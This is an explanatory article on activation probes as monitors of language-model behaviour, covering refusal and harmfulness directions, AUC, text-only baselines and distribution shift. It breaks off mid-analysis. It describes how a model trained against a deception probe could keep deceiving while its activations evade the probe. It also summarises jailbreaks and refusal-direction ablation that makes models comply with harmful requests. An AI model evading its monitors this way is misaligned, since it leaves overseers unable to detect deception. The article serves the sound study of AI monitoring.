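# When activation probes stop tracking a language model's behaviour: fine-tuning, distribution shift and training against the probe

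## What it means for a probe to track behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a language model from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while turning a prompt into an answer. It may predict that the model is about to refuse a request, or that the answer it is writing is a lie. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and at which depth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how they have since adapted probes into safety monitors. Much of the interest in probes comes from how little data and computation they need. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) puts the requirement at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. Probes can also pick up properties that a model's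 statements about itself leave out, so they look like a way to check those statements.

Take one case. A user asks a model whether it would refuse to explain how to pick a lock, and the model says that it would. In a new conversation, with no record of the old one, the user asks for the lock-picking instructions. Before the model writes its first word, a probe reads the activations and returns a score, which is high if they resemble the activations that came before refusals in the probe's training data. Then the model answers, and it either refuses or explains the lock. (This is the procedure, minus the probe, by which Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, measured how well four models predict their own refusals.)

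The case produces a self-claim (the model's statement about what it would do), a probe score (a number computed from its activations) and a behaviour (what the model did). An auditor can check the self-claim against the score, but this check is informative only if the score correlates with the behaviour. A low score after a promise to refuse might mean that the promise was false or that the probe is bad. Agreement between the claim and the score also proves little, because the model could promise to refuse, the probe could score high, and the model could still explain the lock.

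Anyone can tell whether a model refused by reading its answer, which makes refusal a convenient behaviour to test probes on. Probes are needed more for detecting lies, because a lie can have exactly the same text as an honest mistake, so the answer gives a reader much less evidence of which it is.

Tracking is a relation between the probe score and the behaviour, and does not depend on what the model says about itself. A probe tracks a behaviour across a range of conditions if, throughout that range, its score is high when the model goes on to behave that way and low when it does not, even as the topic, phrasing, request length, model version or anything else varies. Tracking comes in degrees and depends on the range, so a probe might track refusal on short English questions but not on long German ones. A correlation on a single test set is a much weaker condition, because many of the things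 that could vary hardly do within one test set.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, and most probes take it from the residual stream.

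For a single prompt to Google's Gemma 4 31B, *Before the Choice* (2026) records 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each, all at the last token before the answer begins, which is about 333,000 numbers for one position in the text. Whoever trains a probe has to choose which numbers to use, typically those from one layer, either at the final token of the prompt or averaged over the last few tokens. Tsatsos averages over the last eight.

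A linear probe scores the chosen activation x by multiplying each number in x by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. The score is written w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, chooses w and b so that the probe's estimated probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), is as close as possible to 1 for the positive examples and to 0 for the negative ones. A simpler method, which needs no fitting, sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones.

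Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of several thousand, and let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5) gets the score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. Adding (1, 2) to the activation makes it (2.5, 2.5), and the score is still 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The score stays the same because the change is at a right angle to w, and this holds for any such change, however large. A small change along w, however, can switch the probe's classification from refusal to non-refusal.

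The classifier is kept this simple partly because a more flexible one can learn the task by itself, whatever the model has computed. A high score may then reflect the probe rather than the representation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) restates this old objection and the standard reply to it, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They train the same kind of probe again on randomised labels, which it can only get right by memorising because they are unrelated to the model's computation. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy mostly reflects its own ability to learn the task.

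### Thresholds, AUC and class separation

A probe flags a case when the case's score exceeds a threshold. The default threshold for logistic regression is zero, where the estimated probability is one half, but users can choose another value. Recall is the share of true cases, such as refusals, that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags. A lower threshold catches more refusals but also produces more false alarms.

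Most papers on probes report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss changes that affect a probe used with a fixed threshold. If every score rose by 5, the AUC would not change, but a probe with its threshold at zero might start to flag everything.

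It often helps to convert the AUC into a distance. Suppose that the scores of the positive cases and those of the negative cases each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. The class separation, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. Draw one score from each group and subtract. The difference follows a bell curve too, with an average of d' and a spread of √2, so it is above zero with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is the AUC. Solving for the separation gives

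d' = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC).

An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of about 1.81. At that separation, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 18%. If the user can tolerate false positives on only 1% of negative cases, the threshold has to be higher and recall falls to about 30%, even though the probe and its AUC are unchanged.

Converting AUC to d' also corrects for the compression of AUC values near 1. An increase in AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.51 to d', compared with 0.18 for an increase from 0.50 to 0.55. For yes-or-no predictions, which come without a score, one can compute d' from a single pair of rates, as Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate). Real scores may not follow bell curves of equal spread, in which case d' is more a convenient unit than a measurement.

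### XSTest and OR-Bench

Work on refusal and harmful requests often uses two collections of prompts. Both were designed to catch models that refuse too much, and probe researchers adopted them later.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that use the vocabulary of dangerous requests. Some use a word with two meanings, while others ask how to do something violent in a video game or for the definition of a crime. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes killing a person. Because the alarming word appears in both versions, a classifier cannot tell them apart by looking for it.

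Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the prompt writing for *OR-Bench* to get far more prompts than anyone could write by hand. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories and then rewrite each request as five prompts that sound harmful but are benign, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Three other models voted on every rewritten prompt, and the team kept the roughly 80,000 that a majority judged safe. From these they drew a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and they added about 600 toxic prompts to balance the benign ones.

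Unlike XSTest, OR-Bench has no matched pairs, so its benign and toxic prompts can differ in many ways besides harmfulness. Its labels are also less certain. Cui and colleagues estimate that, if a tenth of the prompts in the whole collection were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed it are toxic. The share of wrong labels is probably higher in the hard subset, because it contains only prompts that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts than benign ones.

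### From a test score to a check on behaviour

A high score on held-out examples, such as an AUC of 0.95, does not by itself show that a probe is a reliable check on what the model does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe, the examples used to train and test it, the model, and the data the model was trained on, so the score applies only to that combination. It also points out that a probe establishes a correlation. The model may hold information without using it, and the probe may be accurate because it detects something that usually accompanies the model's decision but has no influence on it. This is harmless as long as the detected feature and the decision occur together. Concluding that the probe is a reliable check on behaviour requires five assumptions, which are conditions under which the two can be expected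 to keep occurring together.

1. The label is the behaviour. Asked where to buy a can of coke, an early version of Meta's Llama 2 refused, apparently because "coke" can also mean cocaine. A prompt label, which describes the request, counts this case as harmless. A behaviour label, which describes what the model did, counts it as a refusal. A probe learns whichever label its makers supply. Tsatsos uses prompt labels, and says plainly that they state what a model ought to refuse and that he measures no behaviour. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, let the model respond and label each prompt by whether it answered or declined. Behaviour labels involve decisions too: Röttger and colleagues found it necessary to distinguish full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then helps anyway, and somebody has to decide on which side those fall.

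2. The probe reads more than the wording. If every refused request in the data mentions a weapon and no answered request does, a detector of weapon words gets an AUC of 1 and knows nothing about refusal. The usual safeguard is a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the words of the prompt but no activations. Whatever the probe achieves beyond that baseline is what the activations contribute.

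3. New inputs resemble the training inputs. Ashok and May make this assumption explicit. Their probes give a prediction only when they are confident, and a set of validation examples determines how confident is confident enough. The error guarantee that comes with this method holds only if new inputs are exchangeable with the validation examples, meaning roughly that a new input could just as well have been one of them. Any difference between the inputs a probe was trained on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift, and under a shift the guarantee lapses.

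4. The weights are unchanged. Developers update their models all the time. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory. A frozen probe, one that keeps its old w and b through such an update, relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption: the updated model must represent the property closely enough to the old way for the old classifier to separate the cases. Identical behaviour would not ensure this. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. The frozen probe would then be applying its old weights to rotated vectors.

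5. Nothing has been trained to lower the score. A developer might reward a model for low scores on a deception probe, in the hope of making it more honest. The model can earn that reward by ceasing to deceive. But it can also go on deceiving while its activations shift so that the probe no longer registers the deception, a change known as obfuscation. Since the score depends on one direction among thousands, there may be plenty of room for it. Picking the candidate model with the lowest scores out of several exerts the same pressure in a milder form.

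Researchers can check the labels and the wording with data they already have, before relying on the probe. The inputs, the weights and the training pressure can all change after the test, when nobody may be measuring. If an assumption is false, the probe may still be right, but the old test score is no longer evidence about the new case, and someone has to compare the probe with the model's behaviour again.

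## Whether a refusal probe reads the request or the decision to refuse

Suppose a probe predicts refusal with an AUC of 0.96. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe could reach that figure by detecting harmful requests, without picking up anything about the decision to refuse. Whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it are two properties, and crossing them gives four kinds of case:

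| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Refused harmful: a guide to stealing a car | Accepted harmful: a plan for hacking a government database, presented as a teaching exercise |
| **Harmless request** | Refused harmless: how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy | Accepted harmless: three benefits of yoga |

A training set for a refusal probe often contains only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. The prompt label (harmful or harmless) and the behaviour label (refused or accepted) then always agree, so training on either gives the same probe, and collecting more examples of the same two kinds does not help. Only accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones can show what the probe has learned. A probe that tracks harmfulness gives the accepted harmful requests a high score and the refused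 harmless ones a low score, and one that tracks refusal does the opposite.

In a simple linear model, whether a refusal probe tracks harmfulness or refusal depends on which changes the activation more. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector a to the activation, that a decision to refuse adds a vector b, and that a and b are at right angles. A probe trained on the difference between the averages for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones then has w = a + b. If accepted harmless requests score 0, refused harmful requests score |a|² + |b|², accepted harmful ones |a|², and refused harmless ones |b|². With the threshold halfway between the two training groups, the probe separates accepted harmful requests from refused harmless ones by harmfulness if a is longer than b, and by refusal if b is longer. It classifies the training groups perfectly in either case.

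An ordinary test set barely distinguishes a probe that detects harmful requests from one that detects the decision to refuse. Suppose a model is given 1,000 prompts. It refuses 480 harmful ones and answers 480 harmless ones, but it also answers 20 harmful ones and refuses 20 harmless ones. A classifier that detects harm perfectly, and has no other information about refusal, predicts refusal with 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.96, yet it is wrong about all 40 prompts where harm and refusal don't match. Those 40 matter most when checking a model's claims about its own behaviour, because a model that says it will refuse a harmful request and then answers it has produced one of these mismatches.

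### The refusal direction

The best-known result on refusal uses a direction computed from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each of the few tokens that follow the user's text. From these candidates, they chose the direction that best controlled refusal. When they removed it from the residual stream, the models complied with harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga can be dangerous.

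A single direction therefore appeared to govern refusal. But the averages came from harmful and harmless prompts, and the models' behaviour was used only to choose among the candidate directions. The direction could represent either refusal itself or harmfulness, which then causes refusal. Much of the later work assumed it represented harmfulness.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

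Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on discordant cases in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Chat models receive the user's instruction inside a template of special tokens, some of which follow the instruction and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the instruction with the activation at the last token of the template. Both can carry information about the whole instruction, because a token's activation depends on all the tokens before it.

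The researchers looked at the end of the instruction because the models refused fewer of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection, when the closing template tokens were deleted. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 100.0% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. Without the closing tokens, Llama 2 wrote a fake news article about a political candidate, which it refuses to do when they are present. Since the instruction is the same in both versions, the drop suggests that the model forms part of its decision to refuse while processing the closing tokens. But the refusal rates alone can't rule out the possibility that safety training works less well on unfamiliar formats, such as an incomplete template.

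The activations give better evidence. At each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and those of accepted harmless requests, and then gave any other activation h the score

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where μ₁ is the refused harmful average, μ₂ is the accepted harmless average, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle). A positive score places the activation with the refused harmful requests. Discordant cases play no part in the two averages, which leaves them free to serve as the test.

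At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests were on average closer to refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to accepted harmless ones, across the layers of all three models. At the last token of the template, these discordant cases were instead closer to requests that had received the same response. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens and found that the end of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of discordant case grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

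The formula and the kinds of training example were the same at both positions, so what a probe detects depends on the token position as well as the labels. In the algebra above, a is longer than b at the end of the instruction and shorter at the end of the template. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the closing template tokens, which helps to explain how a direction built from prompt labels could turn refusal on and off so well.

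The models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench, so Zhao and colleagues took accepted harmful requests from another collection, Sorry-Bench, and a difference between the collections could be mistaken for a difference between refusal and acceptance. At the end of the instruction, they also used AdvBench requests that a model accepts once the closing tokens are removed, so the accepted harmful cases may not be comparable across the two positions. The refused harmless requests, whose scores also reverse, are cleaner evidence because they come from XSTest, as do some of the accepted harmless ones.

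An average can also be on the right side of zero while many individual cases are not. Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the end of the instruction into a harmfulness detector, averaging it over all layers and calling a request harmful if the result was positive. Its accuracy on discordant cases and on three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt built to get past a model's refusals) was as follows, in percent:

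| Model | Refused harmless | Accepted harmful | Jailbreak: optimised suffix | Jailbreak: role-play template | Jailbreak: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector classed more than 40% of accepted harmful requests as harmless, even though Zhao and colleagues had included some accepted harmful requests in the examples used to compute the harmful average. So a model that answers a harmful request may have represented the harm and answered anyway, or it may never have represented the harm in a form the detector can find. The jailbreak results were also mixed. Most jailbreaks pushed the refusal score at the end of the template below zero, and in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high, but persuasion sometimes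 turned the harmfulness score negative too. There is good evidence that these models encode harmfulness separately from refusal on average, but this is a much less reliable description of individual cases, at least for the two newer models.

### The inverted question

Clusters of activations are correlational evidence. To find out whether the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction as the difference between the refused and accepted averages at the end of the template. The two point in rather different directions, with an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. (For comparison, activations of refused instructions had an average cosine of 0.57 with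 the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions −0.14.)

Adding either direction to the models' activations makes them refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused 94% of harmless instructions when the harmfulness direction was added at layer nine, and all of them when the refusal direction was added at layer eleven. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. Because both directions lead to refusal, this experiment doesn't distinguish them.

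To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, the researchers followed the request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so detecting harm called for an agreeable answer. If a direction represents harmfulness, adding it to the model's activations on a harmless request should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If it represents refusal, the answer should remain "No", since that is the more refusal-like word.

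Both predictions held in Qwen2. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results from Llama 3, and from Qwen2 with two other wordings of the question, were consistent with this.

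The comparison is uneven because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing template. Adding a vector that close to the answer may make the word "No" more likely, whatever the model has computed about harm. They added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when they confined it to the instruction. That weak result is arguably better evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harmfulness, because it compares the two directions at the same place. They also had to reword the question for Llama 3, since small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request.

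The harmfulness signal varied more across risk categories than the refusal signal did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues asked the inverted question about requests in that category, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction produced "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning produced "No" in 32% of cases, and subtracting the average direction across all categories did so in 52%. A harmfulness probe trained on a few categories may therefore miss other kinds of harm, even if a refusal probe trained on the same prompts generalises well.

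All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof and leave open whether larger models work the same way. Their measure of refusal is also crude. Except in the inverted question, where the answer itself is "No", they count a response as a refusal if it contains one of a list of set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They therefore count a response that apologises and then helps as a refusal, and a polite change of subject as an acceptance. These errors matter more here than in most work on refusal because they move ordinary cases into the discordant cells, which are small. In the example with 1,000 prompts, missing 2% of the 480 refusals of harmful requests would add about 10 false cases to the 20 harmful requests the model really accepted, so a third of that cell would be mislabelled.

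### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse harmless requests, for instance because they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals share an internal signal with refusals of harmful requests. They wrote sets of four matched prompts from common templates, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. In each set, one prompt is about something fictional or unsupported, so the model should say it doesn't know, and another is about a real but sensitive target, so it should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are controls, one for each, with a small edit that makes the request answerable. The researchers used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal, and kept the 213 sets on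 which all six models refused and answered as intended.

For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between the refused prompts and their controls at the last token of the prompt. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. That is an angle of 37 to 46 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The two directions share a large component, but each also has a component specific to its kind of refusal, which becomes pronounced in the last layers. When mapped to the model's vocabulary, the shared component makes words like "sorry" and "regret" more likely, and the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

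Probes transferred much better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, about as well as it did on its own kind (82% to 86%). A probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified 95% to 96% of cases of its own kind, but only 58% to 63% of safety refusals and their controls. Son and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two more recent models and in a matched set derived from XSTest. Moving the threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

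The data include only prompts on which the models behaved as intended, so they contain no discordant cases, and a safety probe could again be detecting the sensitivity of the request rather than the decision to refuse. The safety probe's transfer to knowledge refusals is evidence against this, because those prompts are not supposed to be harmful and a probe that registered only harm would have little to separate them by. A question about a fictional person's phone number may still look slightly more sensitive than its control, however, which would weaken the argument. The knowledge probe seems to depend mostly on something particular to its own prompts, such as an unfamiliar name, so its 96% would be a poor guide to how well it predicts refusal in general.

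Messages in which people disclose suicidal thoughts offer a different test, because they usually express distress and don't ask for harmful help, yet some models decline to engage with them. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) took the difference between average activations on generic harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and used it to score these messages at the last token of the prompt. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, classified each response as an explicit refusal, a deferral to someone else, a generic response that did not engage, or a real attempt to engage. This avoids the problem with matching set phrases, but the classifications can contain errors of their own.

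Only Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B refused disclosures often (roughly 21% to 28% for Phi and 10% to 19% for Llama, depending on the dataset). Across three datasets, the score separated the disclosures they refused from those they engaged with, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama. The class separation ranged from about 0.9 to 2.1 across the two models. All the inputs are disclosures, so a simple contrast between harmful and harmless requests cannot explain the result, and the direction must carry some information about the coming response. It may also carry information about harm, because disclosures differ in how closely they resemble harmful requests, and that resemblance might cause both the high score and the refusal.

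Goel and colleagues removed the direction from the residual stream on subsets in which refused disclosures made up a larger share than usual, which nearly eliminated explicit refusals. In Phi, these fell from between 20% and 31% of responses to at most 0.7%, while removing a random direction changed little. When deferrals and generic responses also count as refusals, Phi still refused 10% to 19% of the disclosures after the removal, whereas Llama refused almost none. So in Phi the direction accounts for explicit refusals much better than for deferrals and generic responses. Whether a probe on this direction tracks refusal in Phi depends on whether the behaviour label includes those less direct responses.

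The disclosures also show that refusal may have little to do with safety. With the refusal direction removed, the models engaged more, but in five of six combinations of model and dataset, a second judge flagged a larger share of their responses as risky. A probe can track refusal accurately and still predict poorly whether the model will respond well.

### Predicting behaviour before the answer

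Researchers can also train probes directly on behaviour labels. Ashok and May do this for several kinds of behaviour, and their probes predict each one before the model has written a token. Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear probe that reads the last token of the input at layer 18 of 32. The labels are easy to collect because a program can usually extract the behaviour from the model's output, and fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough.

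Ashok and May used probes to predict refusals on two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and one that mixes malicious and benign requests. With the confidence cut-off set for 90% accuracy, the probes gave a prediction for about 15% of the questions in one question dataset, 44% in the other, and 83% of the requests in the third dataset. These predictions matched the model's eventual behaviour more than 90% of the time.

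These figures show that activations predict the decision. But a probe trained on behaviour labels can still read the request instead if the data contain few cases where the model's decision doesn't match the type of request. In the experiment with malicious requests, the model had instructions to refuse them. If it had followed those instructions 95% of the time, a probe that detected only malice would have been right about 95% of its decisions. The high coverage on this dataset may partly reflect how easy it is to recognise a malicious request.

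Ashok and May's experiments on multiple-choice questions raise the same issue. The model writes an explanation before it picks an answer, and the probe predicts the pick. Here the behaviour label is the option the model chooses, and the correct option takes the place of the prompt label, so the discordant cases are the questions the model gets wrong. The probe tended to be less accurate on these, though perhaps only because hard questions are hard for both the model and the probe. Ashok and May also let confident probes replace the model's own answers on 27 datasets of questions and other classification tasks. This reduced computation by 65% on average and made the answers slightly more accurate on several datasets. The accuracy gains could arise if the probe partly reads which option is correct and sometimes gives that option when the model would have chosen another. However, separate probes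 trained to predict whether the model would answer incorrectly performed close to chance. The activations therefore seem to contain a lot of information about which answer the model will choose, but almost none that a linear probe can use to predict whether that answer is wrong.

Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, which limits how well any of these probes can predict refusals. The same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next, but a probe that reads only the prompt's activations gives both runs the same score. Suppose the model refuses half of the prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and a probe gives every prompt in the first half the same high score and every prompt in the second half the same low score. A randomly chosen refusal then scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal with probability 0.81, and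 the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.90, and no probe that reads only the prompt can do better on these prompts.

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, took this randomness into account by having Qwen3.5 9B answer each of 500,000 prompts from real conversations four times. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and trained a second, smaller network to predict the mean of the four averages from the activations on the prompt. On new prompts from the same source, the predictions accounted for 87% of the variation between prompts. On two quite different collections not used in training, they accounted for 73% and 68%. A linear map from the last token of the prompt did worse, at 78%, 61% and 50%. Much of this variation presumably reflects what the answers are about, which the prompt largely determines, so the percentages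 alone are not evidence about behaviour.

He and Jiralerspong used WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that bring out unexpected behaviour in chat models, including deception and harmful responses about self-harm. They trained linear probes on the activations of real answers, with behaviour labels from a language model acting as judge, and then applied the probes to answer activations predicted by a network. They also trained probes to predict the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. The probes applied to predicted answers were more accurate than these direct probes in all four groups of behaviours, though some of the gains were small. One likely reason is that the network needs no behaviour labels and learned from half a million prompts, whereas the direct probes had fewer than 1,600 labelled ones. He and Jiralerspong note that the judge's labels lack extensive checks against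 human judgement.

Repeated sampling also gives the strictest comparison between a request and a response. The four answers to a WeirdChat prompt follow the identical request, so if one is deceptive and another honest, the request cannot explain the difference, and a probe that reads only the prompt cannot detect it. He and Jiralerspong's probes on real answers can score each answer separately, but only after the model has written it.

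## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the wording of the prompt

A model computes its activations from the text of the prompt, so a probe that scores a prompt has no other information about the request. The activations are useful because the model's processing can make a property like harmfulness easier to extract from them than from the raw words. But they also encode many simpler facts, such as which words the prompt contains and whether it is a question. If one of these facts correlates with the label in the training data, the probe can use it as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but isn't the property the label describes. Such a probe can get a very high score on test prompts from the same dataset and then fail on prompts from other sources.

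A text-only baseline, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe, shows roughly how accurate the probe could be if it used only shortcuts in the wording. Suppose that a classifier based on word counts reaches 97% accuracy and the probe reaches 99%. The probe could be detecting harm or just counting words, because both methods score close to 100% when the words almost determine the label. If the probe only matches the baseline, we have one less reason to believe that it detects more than wording, but the match is no evidence that it doesn't. Finding out requires prompts to which a harm detector and a word counter would give different labels.

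Beating the baseline is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on how good the baseline is. A word counter trained on a few hundred prompts may never have seen the word "murder", whereas a language model has learned that it is close in meaning to "kill". The probe's lead might come from this general knowledge of language rather than from information about what the model is about to do. A stronger text classifier can reverse the result. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. With false positive rates of 3% to 4% for both, Llama Guard caught 97% of harmful requests and the probe caught 65%. On jailbreaks, the probe caught 60% and Llama Guard 29%. The comparison is uneven, since Llama Guard specialises in harmful requests and the probe's training data excluded the datasets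 used to test it.

### Word counts and probes on familiar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known negative result on probes for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues paired a dataset of harmful prompts with a dataset of harmless ones, recorded the last layer's activation at the last token, and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The labels record whether each prompt is harmful, so the experiments test whether a probe detects harmful requests but not whether it predicts refusals. Accuracy on the held-out fifth of the prompts was above 98% for every combination of model and datasets.

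They then trained naive Bayes classifiers on the text of the same prompts. Such a classifier scores a prompt by adding up how much more often each word, or each run of two or three words, occurs in the harmful training prompts than in the harmless ones. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most combinations. The probes were somewhat more accurate, but this baseline was already so high that they could not improve on it by much.

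Word counts do so well partly because each dataset holds only harmful or only harmless prompts. Datasets differ in length, tone, topic and format, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a linear classifier on activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, in a benchmark compiled from 18 datasets, and it was right 89% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first layer of three models, where the model has done very little processing of the prompt. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, and probes on the middle and last layers reached 99.5% or more. Most of the accuracy on familiar data therefore requires almost none of the model's computation.

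### Harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets

For a harder test, Wang and colleagues used prompts from sources the probes had not been trained on. They trained the probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench and Dolly prompts that each probe flagged as harmful, with the harmful training set in brackets.

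| Model | HarmBench (BeaverTailsEval) | Dolly (BeaverTailsEval) | HarmBench (ForbiddenQuestions) | Dolly (ForbiddenQuestions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5 | 18.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
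| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Each of the fourteen probes missed at least 69% of the harmful HarmBench prompts, and nine flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench prompts. They did slightly better on AdvBench, but the best probe caught only 43%.

These percentages all come from one fixed threshold, and each test dataset contains a single class, so they only partly show whether a new threshold would fix the probe. A new threshold would fix a probe that scores every new harmful prompt below the old one but still ranks most of them above the harmless prompts. If the probe has lost that ranking, no threshold would help. For the Qwen2.5 7B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, we can put bounds on the ranking by pairing each HarmBench prompt with each Dolly prompt. The probe flags only the Dolly prompt in 18.6% × 89.5% ≈ 17% of the pairs, so it ranks those in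 the wrong order. It flags only the HarmBench prompt in 10.5% × 81.4% ≈ 9% of them, so it ranks those in the right order. In the remaining pairs, both prompts fall on the same side of the threshold, and their order is unknown. The AUC is the share of pairs in the right order, so it lies between 0.09 and 0.83.

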